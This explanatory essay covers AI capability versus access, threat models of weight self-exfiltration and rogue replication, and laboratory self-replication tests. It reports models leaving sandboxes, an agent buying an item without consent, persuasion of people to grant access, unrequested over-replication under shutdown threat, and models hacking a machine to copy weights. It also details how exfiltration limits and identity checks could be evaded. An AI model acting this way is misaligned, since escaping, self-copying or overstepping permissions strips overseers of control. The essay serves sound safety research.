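# Which dangerous AI capabilities depend on access the system does not yet have

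## What a model can do and what it has access to

How much harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do depends on its capability and its access. Capability is what the model can do if someone gives it everything the task requires. Access is the resources and channels it can act through, such as a network connection, computing power, money, passwords, and people who read its answers. For example, a model may be capable of administering a web server but have no connection to one. Connecting it to a server would let it do so without any change to the model itself.

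A model gains most of its capability in training, which takes months, but its access can change in an afternoon, and often a customer changes it without the developer's involvement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers concentrate on access for now, because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would let an AI system slip out of human control or how much of each it would need. The playbook comes from Apollo Research, which audits AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and builds on a vocabulary that other researchers there published in 2023.

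### How a hosted model acts

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with that calculation alone, which takes a list of word fragments and produces a score for every fragment that might come next. Other software picks a fragment, adds it to the list and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Most users never have a copy of the weights. They use a hosted model, whose weights are stored on servers in a data centre, and their computers send requests and receive text over the internet.

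A language model produces text, so it can send an email or open a file only if another program reads its output and acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The programmer gives the model a list of operations it may request, such as a database query. When the model's output contains such a request (a tool call), the programmer's software carries out the operation and sends the result back as more text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit. Most tools run on the customer's own computers, but a few, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers.

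Engineers call the software around the model a harness, and a model that runs in a loop with tools an agent. Both terms are still used loosely. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that people increasingly use "harness" for "everything the model needs and does not itself supply", but that there is no single agreed definition. Agents that write and run code came into wide use in early 2025, and *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate that spending on AI coding applications had reached an annual rate of $34 billion by September 2026.

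Careful deployers have agents run code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. ("Deployer" here means whoever runs the model and decides what to connect it to, whether the developer or a customer.) Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a sandbox with one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and no internet connection, so the model cannot download a missing software library. The model's weights are outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which the harness also runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. Saying that a model is "in a sandbox" therefore usually means that its commands take effect only there.

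A public library might lend books through a program written by a volunteer. The librarian uploads the program's source code to a sandbox like Anthropic's and asks the model to look for mistakes. The model reads the files, writes and runs a short test, and reports that the program accepts a return date earlier than the loan date. It does all of this without network access. But the library's live server may be running an older version of the program. To find out whether that server has the same flaw, the model would have to send it a request, which the sandbox blocks.

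### Capability in principle, now, and within reach

The vocabulary from 2023 belongs to Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They start from an AI system's effects on the world and work backwards through the causes: the system's behaviour, then the access, capabilities and tendencies that produce the behaviour, then the training that produced those. Their word for access is "available affordances", which they define as "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available. They then split capability in three:

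- *Absolute capabilities* are the behaviours a system could show given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it can get them from where it is. A trained chatbot in cold storage, which nobody has loaded onto a computer, is still absolutely capable of conversation.
- *Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours it could show right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
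- *Reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually make available to itself from its present position. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can get to an online calculator.

A little notation makes the relation exact. Write C(*a*) for everything a model can do with access *a*, and *a*₀ for the access it has now. Its contextual capabilities are C(*a*₀). Its absolute capabilities are the union of C(*a*) over every conceivable *a*. Its reachable capabilities are the union of C(*a*) over each *a* that the model can get to from *a*₀ in a series of steps, where every step uses only the access gained so far. Staying put counts as a series of no steps, so

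contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute.

In the library example, finding the flaw in the uploaded code is a contextual capability, while checking the live server is an absolute one. Checking the server is also a reachable capability if the model's present access includes a way to do it, such as a gap in the sandbox or a librarian willing to check.

The sets can grow separately. When a developer trains a model on a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may grow a lot, even though all it can do during training is predict the next piece of text. When a deployer connects a finished model to the internet, its absolute capabilities stay the same and the other two sets grow. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that any proposal to widen a system's access should be audited, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

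The calculator example shows a weakness in their definition of absolute capability. "Any hypothetical set" of affordances would include a connection to a much better model, so a feeble system that could pass questions along would count as absolutely capable of nearly everything. Harding and Sharadin give a tighter definition, in which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and tools and harness are part of the background conditions of the test. A claim that a model "can" do something is therefore incomplete until the tester says what the model had to work with. Harding and Sharadin also borrow from philosophy a distinction between generic abilities (someone can hit a home run) and specific ones (someone can hit a home run on the next pitch). A batter who has left the bat at home keeps the generic ability but loses the specific one, and a skilled model without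 a network is in roughly the same position.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts internet and search access as a capability rather than separating access from skill. Readers of a company's safety document therefore have to check whether "dangerous capability" means skill alone or also access. Sharkey and colleagues point out that watching a system's behaviour can prove that it is capable of something but can never conclusively prove that it is not. A model that fails a task in a bare sandbox may have lacked the skill, or it may have lacked only the tools or access it needed.

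### The gates and who controls them

A gate is a point at which someone can grant or refuse a kind of access. Four gates often come up in discussions of dangerous AI: those to computing power, the internet, money and the model's own weights.

Computing power covers both the chips that run the model and the machine that carries out its commands. Developers commonly rent the chips. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes developers keeping control of the software while a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft physically controls the hardware. Either the developer or the cloud company can stop the model. Whoever sets up the sandbox chooses the machine that carries out the commands. One processor and 5 GiB of memory are enough to test a library's lending program but far from enough to run a large model.

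The deployer controls the internet connection, sometimes together with the developer. On Anthropic's service, the customer switches web search on and Anthropic performs the searches, so either can withhold access. A tool that fetches public pages gives a model far less access than an open connection over which it can send anything to anyone.

The account holder decides whether a model can spend money, subject to the identity checks that banks and cloud companies require. A model that lacks the means to pay is different from one that only lacks permission. Stix and colleagues describe a case where a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before doing anything irreversible. Because it had a way to pay, its training was the only barrier. For that reason, Stix and colleagues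 distinguish permissions (what a system may do) from affordances (what it has the means to do), and recommend keeping both to the minimum the task requires. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic similarly distinguishes permission settings, which determine whether a command runs, from isolation, which limits what a running command can access.

A hosted model runs on its weights but cannot read them, because its commands go to a different machine. The developer controls access to the weights, with some help from the cloud company, whose hardware holds the same copy in memory for long periods while it answers millions of requests. A developer can also permanently give up that control by publishing the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", meaning that anyone may download it and run it on suitable hardware. Whoever holds the weights becomes the deployer, and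 so also decides about the network, the tools and the sandbox. This is why researchers worry more about theft of the weights, or a model copying them out by itself, than about most other losses of control over access.

Credentials are easier to overlook because passwords and digital keys often reach an agent without anyone having decided that they should. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent on a cloud server inherits whatever access is available there: keys stored in the system's settings, the right to run commands, a path to internal services, and storage that outlasts the task. A key to a cloud account gives an agent both computing power and money. In an early version of its agent service, Anthropic ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. Its engineers considered issuing weaker keys, but that would have meant relying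 on assumptions about what Claude could not do with them, and they judged that Claude was getting steadily smarter. Instead, they moved the keys out of reach of the sandbox where the code runs. For many outside services, a separate program now fetches the key from a vault and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever handles the key.

The people who read a model's output also give it a form of access, one that is easy to miss. Sharkey and colleagues list monitors "and the people looking at them" among the interfaces through which a system can act, alongside robot arms and code interpreters. A deployer can cut off the network, the budget and the keys and still have a useful model, but a model whose output nobody can read isn't worth running. The library's sandbox has no outside connection, but the information in the model's report on the faulty date check still gets out when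 the librarian reads it.

### How missing access arrives

An AI system most often gains access because its deployer grants it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the models that AI companies use internally, explains that a system doing research needs computing power to run experiments, software to analyse them and the internet to read papers, and that a company that supplies these generously may gain a considerable advantage over its competitors. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers would have rejected out of hand, a year earlier, giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Asking a person to approve each action has turned out to be a weak check. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure alone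 does not prove carelessness, but the engineers also found that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw.

Access can also come from someone other than the deployer. A user may build a new harness around a model, or a thief may copy its weights. Someone may also provide access innocently, as when the librarian opens the live lending page, types in an impossible return date and tells the model what happened. The model now has confirmation that the live server has the flaw. The deployer's network block held throughout, but the librarian's browser sent a request that the sandbox would have blocked.

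Finally, the model may take access that nobody meant it to have. Anthropic reports that its models have left a sandbox to finish a task. A model might also get access through people. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a single terminal. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into connecting it to the internet, in which case its reachable capabilities would be large even though its contextual ones were small. Stix and colleagues give the same warning about users who do not understand what they are approving. Persuasion is hard to categorize because a person grants the access but the model causes them to do it. It belongs with taking access, because a deployer who wants to prevent it has to plan for the model's skill as well as for human error.

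Intended and accidental access call for different checks. In Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), deployment audits examine the access people give a system on purpose, and security audits look for access it might get by accident. Reachable capability covers only what a model could obtain by its own actions, including by persuasion. It leaves out access people later grant for ordinary business reasons, as when a manager connects the model to the company's servers. An assessment of what a model can reach may therefore be out of date after the next product launch, even if it was correct when made.

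Capability and access are independent in principle, but Sharkey and colleagues expect them to rise together in the most capable systems. A very capable system is expensive, which makes it a target for theft, and it is also better able to escape on its own. Businesses also have more reason to give access to a system that can do the work.

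## Threat models: what a model would need to run outside its developer's control

A threat model describes step by step how a particular harm could happen, so that defenders can see where to interrupt it. Several threat models involve an AI model that ends up running on computers its developer does not control, either because someone took the weights or because the model copied them out itself.

Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman AI, wrote an influential essay in 2023 on the second possibility, which he called self-exfiltration. His rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model as long as it runs on the developer's own servers. Once it runs on someone else's, the developer has to find the owners of those machines and persuade them to stop it, and they may be slow or unwilling. The loss of control is probably permanent, because copies and backups are easy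 to make and very hard to track down. Leike separates whether a model could copy itself out from whether it would. Whether it would depends on its goals and on whether someone inside or outside the company instructs it to.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, extended the scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In its version, a model escapes or its weights are stolen, leaked or deliberately published. Agents running on those weights then earn money, buy or steal computing power, start more copies of themselves and hide from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to these agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

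Both accounts describe a series of steps, each dependent on the one before, and at every step someone could refuse the model access.

| Step | What the model needs | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Permission or a way to read them | The developer and its cloud company |
| Moving them out | An outbound connection with enough capacity | Whoever runs the data centre |
| Finding hardware | Servers with enough memory to run the model | Cloud companies, chip sellers, owners of existing machines |
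| Paying for it | Income and a way to spend it | Customers, banks, payment companies |
| Staying in operation | Hosts who do not switch it off | Hosts, network operators, police |

### Obtaining the weights

A hosted model cannot read its own weights, so to obtain them it would have to break into the system that stores them or use access it was given for another purpose. The American research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways an attacker might steal a developer's weights. RAND focused on human thieves and foreign states, and software could not carry out some of these attacks, such as an armed break-in. Others, such as using an exposed password, need only a network connection and some skill.

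RAND sorts defences into five levels by the attacker they should stop, from amateurs at level one to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level five. In 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach level five. From level three upwards, even authorised staff work with the weights only through interfaces designed to make copying difficult. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. These measures should also work against a model using an employee's credentials, because the interface restricts the account whether a person or a model is using it.

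When a developer publishes a model's weights, this step is unnecessary because anyone can copy them. Weights have also leaked by accident. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which people irreversibly leaked the weights of one of the most capable models of its time.

An agent can also escape human supervision without having a copy of any model's weights. It could run on a rented computer and send requests to a hosted model through an ordinary customer account. The company hosting the model could cut it off by closing the account, and the agent would have to find another provider. As long as only a few companies offer models that are good enough, they have a strong means of stopping it. This control weakens as capable open-weight models become available, because the agent could run one itself.

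### Moving the weights out

Most secrets are small. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, point out that a valuable training method can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights are different because they are so large. A developer can keep them on a few secured servers and limit how much data leaves those servers. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the connection lets out at most *R* bytes per day, then the transfer takes at least

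*T* = *S* / *R* days.

To get past this limit, even a cleverer model has to reduce *S*, get *R* raised, or find a route the limit does not cover, such as a person who carries a storage drive out of the building.

RAND put the size of some frontier models at one terabyte or more in 2024 and suggested several limits on outbound data. It also advised developers to assume that the "effective" size is at least ten times smaller than the real one. Models often still work well when each weight is rounded to four bits, and a part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might already be dangerous. Dividing both sizes by RAND's limits gives these minimum times:

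| Limit on outbound data | One terabyte | One tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour from one server | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month for one researcher | 83 years | 8 years |
| The same quota for each of 50 researchers, all used for copying | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights' full size a year, over all connections | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | 20 months | 2 months |

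With a quota of one gigabyte a month each, fifty accounts used for the same purpose could together use fifty gigabytes, so RAND recommends capping the number of accounts as well as the quota. The limit on the isolated network could be stricter, but several people have to approve anything that leaves it.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about these limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work and others calling them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Figures from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) help explain the disagreement. The paper considers a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a user who receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 5% of the model's size a year would allow 180 gigabytes out,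 enough for roughly 16,000 such users. The paper assumes 100 million daily users, so the developer would have to split the service into about 6,000 separately limited installations or accept a much looser limit. Half an hour of generated video a day would multiply each user's traffic tens of thousands of times. A strict limit is therefore realistic for a research server, which has little reason to send out much data, but very hard to apply to a popular public service.

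Compressing a model's weights shortens the transfer. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika, 2024) estimated that making the weights up to 16 times smaller could cut it from months to days. Brown and colleagues later estimated that the weights could be made 16 to 100 times smaller. Their main tests of how well compressed models still worked used models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the figures for a model hundreds of times larger are an extrapolation. The researchers also assume that the intruder has already reached unencrypted weights, which is the previous step in the chain.

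A longer transfer gives the developer more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume that the chance of detection, *p*, is the same every day, so a transfer lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With their value of 0.1% a day, a 1,000-day transfer has about a 37% chance of success and a ten-day transfer about 99%. At 1% a day, the 1,000-day transfer would almost certainly fail, but the ten-day transfer would still have about a 90% chance of success. Nobody has measured *p*, and it probably rises when more data moves at once, which their formula ignores. Still, the calculation shows that limiting traffic achieves little unless somebody also monitors it.

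RAND adds that the whole approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. Another problem with relying on security at this stage, according to Leike, is that tighter security stops weaker models first, so any model that does get out will be more capable and could do more harm.

### Finding hardware

According to RAND, someone who holds a model's weights needs only two more things to run it. One is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. The other is inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model. In 2024 RAND put its cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so a copy that wrote a million tokens a day would cost less than $5 a day. But that price is for a large provider that keeps its chips busy with many customers. A lone copy would need enough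 memory to hold the entire model even when idle.

The 1.8-trillion-parameter model would take up 3.6 terabytes at full size, or 0.9 terabytes at four bits per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and providers commonly rent out servers with eight of them. The model would need at least six of these servers at full size, or at least two at four bits.

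The companies that rent out these servers may be able to refuse customers they cannot identify. They could require proof of identity, as banks do, and each purchase leaves a payment record. Eight-chip servers are expensive, specialised machines, and a buyer has no obvious private use for a hundred of them. A growing population of agents would also become easier to notice, because it would need more servers, accounts and payments.

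But a model could avoid strict identity checks by renting from a less careful seller. Many small companies rent out chips, their checks vary widely, and a country that wants to attract AI businesses may not require strict ones. Large numbers of gaming cards that can also run models are already privately owned. Even a strict check shows only who is renting the server, not on whose behalf, so a person who has agreed to help, or who doesn't know who the real customer is, will pass it using their real identity.

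The two sides mostly disagree about scale. Strict checks could probably keep an escaped model from acquiring thousands of servers, but keeping it from ever acquiring two seems much harder. How useful the checks are therefore depends on how large a rogue population must be to be dangerous, which no published threat model has settled. The checks also don't stop an agent from taking over machines it hasn't rented. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that Palisade Research has observed models copying themselves onto other machines without human help.

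### Paying for it

Leike thought an escaped model might settle into an economic niche, possibly a criminal one, that covered its cloud bills, but he did not expect it to become rich. METR also looked at crime, particularly email fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment.

Legitimate work has an advantage as a way for an escaped model to earn money, because nobody is trying to stop it. But customers usually want to know whom they are paying, and payment companies want a name on the account. The model would also be competing with its own developer, which offers the same model or a better one on cheaper hardware, with a contract and customer support. Customers would probably have little reason to choose the escaped copy unless it did something the developer forbids.

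Crime avoids that competition, and the market for online fraud is already large. But victims report their losses and ask banks to reverse payments, and human criminals would compete for the same victims, perhaps with the help of similar models. An agent that succeeds at fraud must still buy computing power, and regulating the sellers may be easier than catching fraudsters. Skeptics point out that sellers already fail to check many of their customers.

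For a model that pays its own way, the price of computing power may matter as much as the source of income. In *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that this price will rise as models become smarter, because the same chip will then earn more. If the equivalent of one H100 could run a true human-level software engineer, it ought to rent for over $250,000 a year at current pay for engineers, or about $28 an hour. A smarter model would earn more per chip, but so would everyone else's, and the rent would rise towards what the best-placed user can earn. An escaped model with no legal identity is unlikely to be that user, so honest work might not cover the rent. It could still get by if crime paid better than engineering, or if it used stolen computing power. Trials are needed to measure how much agents can earn in practice.

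### Staying in operation

An agent that has weights, hardware and an income still has to avoid being switched off. METR argued that competent agents could spread themselves over many small groups of servers and hide most of them. Human criminal networks have survived determined efforts to remove them, and a population of agents would have far more skilled labour than any gang. The counterargument is that this labour requires servers, which use electricity, send traffic and cost money, so a larger population would also have more to hide.

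Staying hidden after an escape takes real skill in computer security. If tests showed convincingly that a model lacked that skill, developers would have good grounds to believe it could not keep running for long after escaping. They would learn much less from those tests about what the model could do inside the company, using access the company had granted it.

An escaped model might also survive but gradually become irrelevant. Leike expected such a model to fall behind because it could not train a better successor. Training takes world-class expertise and far more computing power than running a finished model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Meanwhile, developers would keep improving their models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed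 for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an escaped model whose methods stayed the same for two years would need eight times as much computing power as its rivals for the same result. Leike adds that a model trying to improve itself would also face the alignment problem, since it could not be sure that the altered version would share its goals. If it did know how to improve itself, its original developer could probably use the same ability with many more chips.

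An escaped agent does not have to train anything to keep up if it can switch to newer open-weight models as they are published. Its instructions, records and money would carry over, but the new model might not share its goals, which could give the agent a reason not to switch. A model that does fall behind keeps the capabilities it had. If it could help someone build a weapon on the day it escaped, it can still do so two years later, unless defences have improved. Falling behind reduces its influence relative to other models, which matters most in scenarios where AI systems compete for power.

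An escaped model falls behind only if developers keep improving their own models. In the online discussion *but have the weights left the server*, a commenter grants that rogue AIs could not improve themselves faster than AIs inside the laboratories, but thinks they might still lead to an AI takeover by making it impossible to pause development. If governments halted AI research while rogue agents continued it, the agents might catch up, and fear of that could prevent a halt. Governments able to halt the largest AI companies could probably also cut off most of the chips available to a few rogue agents. Cutting off every chip would be harder than enforcing the halt, because the companies have known addresses and rogue agents may not.

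### Why the scenario lost priority

METR gave rogue replication lower priority, although it found no decisive barrier to it, and put more effort into measuring whether models can speed up AI research. There is a good case for that order. A model skilled enough to survive on its own will almost certainly have worked inside its developer's company first, with far more computing power than it could rent and with access to the code that trains its successors. It could do serious damage there without moving any weights. Robert Wiblin, discussing a later METR report on AI companies, describes this kind of internal rogue deployment, in which agents run on the company's own computers without permission. Human criminals with the same open-weight model could also do much of what a population of rogue models might do, so a model without an owner may add less danger than it first appears to.

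There are still reasons to take replication seriously. If an agent has no owner, there is no one behind it to arrest or bargain with. Replication is also relatively concrete, and easier to test for than a disposition to sabotage research. Even someone who does not expect rogue populations to cause a disaster might want to know whether a model could sustain one, because a model that clearly could not is probably limited in other dangerous capabilities too. The ability to replicate can therefore serve as a warning sign that is fairly easy to check.

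Company safety policies have moved in the same direction as METR. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. The ability to replicate was among the early triggers but had been dropped by version 3.0, in February 2026. The four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

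The threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to the old concern, and it depends partly on access. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The harm is sabotage, most likely inside an AI company, and a system could cross the threshold without being able to survive elsewhere. Weights still matter in the policy, mainly because people might steal them. For new biological weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level four, but it says it cannot commit to doing so alone.

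OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lists autonomous replication as a research category. OpenAI studies the risks in these categories but does not set thresholds or require safeguards for them, as it does for its tracked categories. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 revision removed that level and added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers.

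These changes mean that a model could pass a replication test without automatically triggering a new safeguard at Anthropic or OpenAI. They are not evidence that models cannot replicate. The newer triggers are also not easy to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the AI research threshold it used at the time, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

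### Necessary conditions and likelihood

If *p*₁ is the probability that a model obtains its weights, *p*₂ the probability that it then gets them out, and so on to *p*₅, the probability of the whole chain is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If all five were 50%, the chance of completing the chain would be about 3%, and if all five were 90%, it would be about 59%. METR's finding that there is no decisive barrier means only that none of the probabilities is close to zero, so it is compatible with either figure. Threat models do not supply these numbers, and neither would more reasoning about the steps. The probabilities depend on how skilled a particular model is, how particular sellers behave, how attentive particular security teams are, and whether the model would try at all.

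Estimating the factors separately and multiplying them as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because it would make the risk look lower than it is. A model that has broken into a well-defended weight store has shown that it is good at computer security, which makes it more likely to stay hidden afterwards.

A threat model does establish which conditions a given route requires. If any one factor is zero, *P* is zero, so a developer that can show that the weights cannot leave its premises does not need to know how many chip sellers check identities. But this holds only for that route. Publishing the weights sets the first two factors to one, and a rogue deployment inside the company requires none of the five conditions.

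## Laboratory tests of self-replication

In a laboratory test of self-replication, researchers give a model some of the access it would need and see whether it can do the rest. If they supply the hardware, for instance, the success rate they report doesn't account for the chance that the model would fail to find hardware itself. A model that passes the test could therefore replicate on its own only if it could also obtain the access the researchers supplied.

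A complete copy includes the model's weights as well as its harness, because the developer can cut off an agent that still relies on a hosted model.

### Separate steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, a benchmark that divides replication into separate tasks. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, supplied controlled environments with simplified versions of the real obstacles. In one task a model must pass a financial service's identity check, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider. The published trend covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. On those tasks, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

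The top models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to those machines. Banks and cloud companies could refuse access at the steps the models handled best, although a simulated identity check may be much easier to pass than a real one.

A score of 60% is an average over tasks, but an escaped model would have to complete the whole chain. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages, it would complete the chain about 13% of the time. With success rates of 90% at two stages and 30% at the other two, the average would still be 60%, but the model would complete the chain only about 7% of the time. The institute found uneven scores, which always give a lower product than equal scores with the same average.

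The UK AI Security Institute judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It also warned that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often could not train them further and did not always build a harness suited to them. The newest models it tested date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Copying to a machine the testers hand over

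In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems could copy themselves in one continuous task. They gave each system its own weights and program files, login details for a service that allocates machines, and a target machine with a data-centre chip. Then they told it to copy itself. A trial counted as a success if the model and its harness were both running on the target and answered a greeting.

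Of 32 systems tested, 11 replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters, and a version of Mistral Large, with 123 billion, each succeeded in seven trials. A 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Success rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.69 between success and scores on a public benchmark. Even the best models in the study ranked well below OpenAI's o1. Ten trials is a small sample, so seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%.

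Pan and colleagues mainly chose models with downloadable weights, so that each copy could run independently. In earlier tests by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, the tested model had to install a small open-weight model, such as Mistral-7B, as a stand-in for itself. The smaller model would probably have been unable to replicate any further.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded from their tests that their models were far from being able to replicate. Pan and colleagues suspect that those testers failed to bring out the models' full abilities. That may be right, but Pan's team left out an important part of the problem, gaining access to a device, because they define self-replication as making a copy on a device the system can already access.

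In a further experiment, a 72-billion-parameter model copied itself to another server without being explicitly told to replicate. But its task was to keep the system running through an upgrade that would permanently shut down the old version, so copying itself was a fairly obvious way to do what the researchers had asked. They describe a successful run but do not report how often the model succeeded.

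### Replication that nobody requested

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of unrequested copying more systematically. The researchers gave agents control of a cluster, a group of computers that can run many copies of a service, and access to its manuals and logs. Each agent ran as a service on that cluster. In one scenario, the agent had to keep response times acceptable under heavy load. In the other, it had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept removing copies of it. The researchers tested each of 21 models ten times in each scenario.

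Adding copies is how engineers normally deal with heavy load, so replication alone proves little here. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted the trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required. If *n*ₜ is the number of copies in trial *t*, *N* the number required and *T* the number of trials, then

overuse rate = (number of trials with *n*ₜ > *N*) / *T*.

More than half the models showed what the researchers call a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Under heavy load, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial, but Qwen always made too many copies and Claude never did. When copies kept disappearing, Claude made too many in 90% of trials and Qwen in none. How often a model makes too many copies in one scenario is therefore a poor guide to how often it will in another. Some of the extra copies may have been sensible, since spares are useful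 when something keeps deleting them.

Many agents were better at making copies than at solving the problem. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B added copies in every trial of the second scenario, but in nine of ten it left them where the process could keep removing them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which agents were also better at replicating than at responding correctly under pressure.

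The researchers then repeated the heavy-load scenario but forbade the agents to use cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating entirely. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their own figures show Claude Sonnet 4 still adding copies in all ten trials, though never more than the task needed. When they added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini replicated in three trials instead of two, and made too many copies in two trials instead of none. They interpret this as a tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but a change of one or two trials in ten could easily be chance.

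The closed models in this study ran on their developers' servers, outside the cluster. Their "replicas" were copies of the service and contained no weights, so the developers could have stopped all of them at once. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests. Together, these results are better evidence that agents carelessly use the resources they control than that they try to escape.

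### Breaking into the target first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published the first test in which the agent had to break into the target machine and then copy a model onto it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave the agent a starting machine, a set of weights and a harness that approved every command automatically. They also told it which machine to attack. The target had the right chips and enough disk space to run the model. It had one deliberately simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add. Real applications would rarely offer such a direct route to control of the whole machine.

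The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so the researchers put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the starting machine for them to copy. A successful run by Claude therefore produced a working copy of Qwen.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
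|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
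| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability. Refusals might still prevent some replication in practice, but they offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

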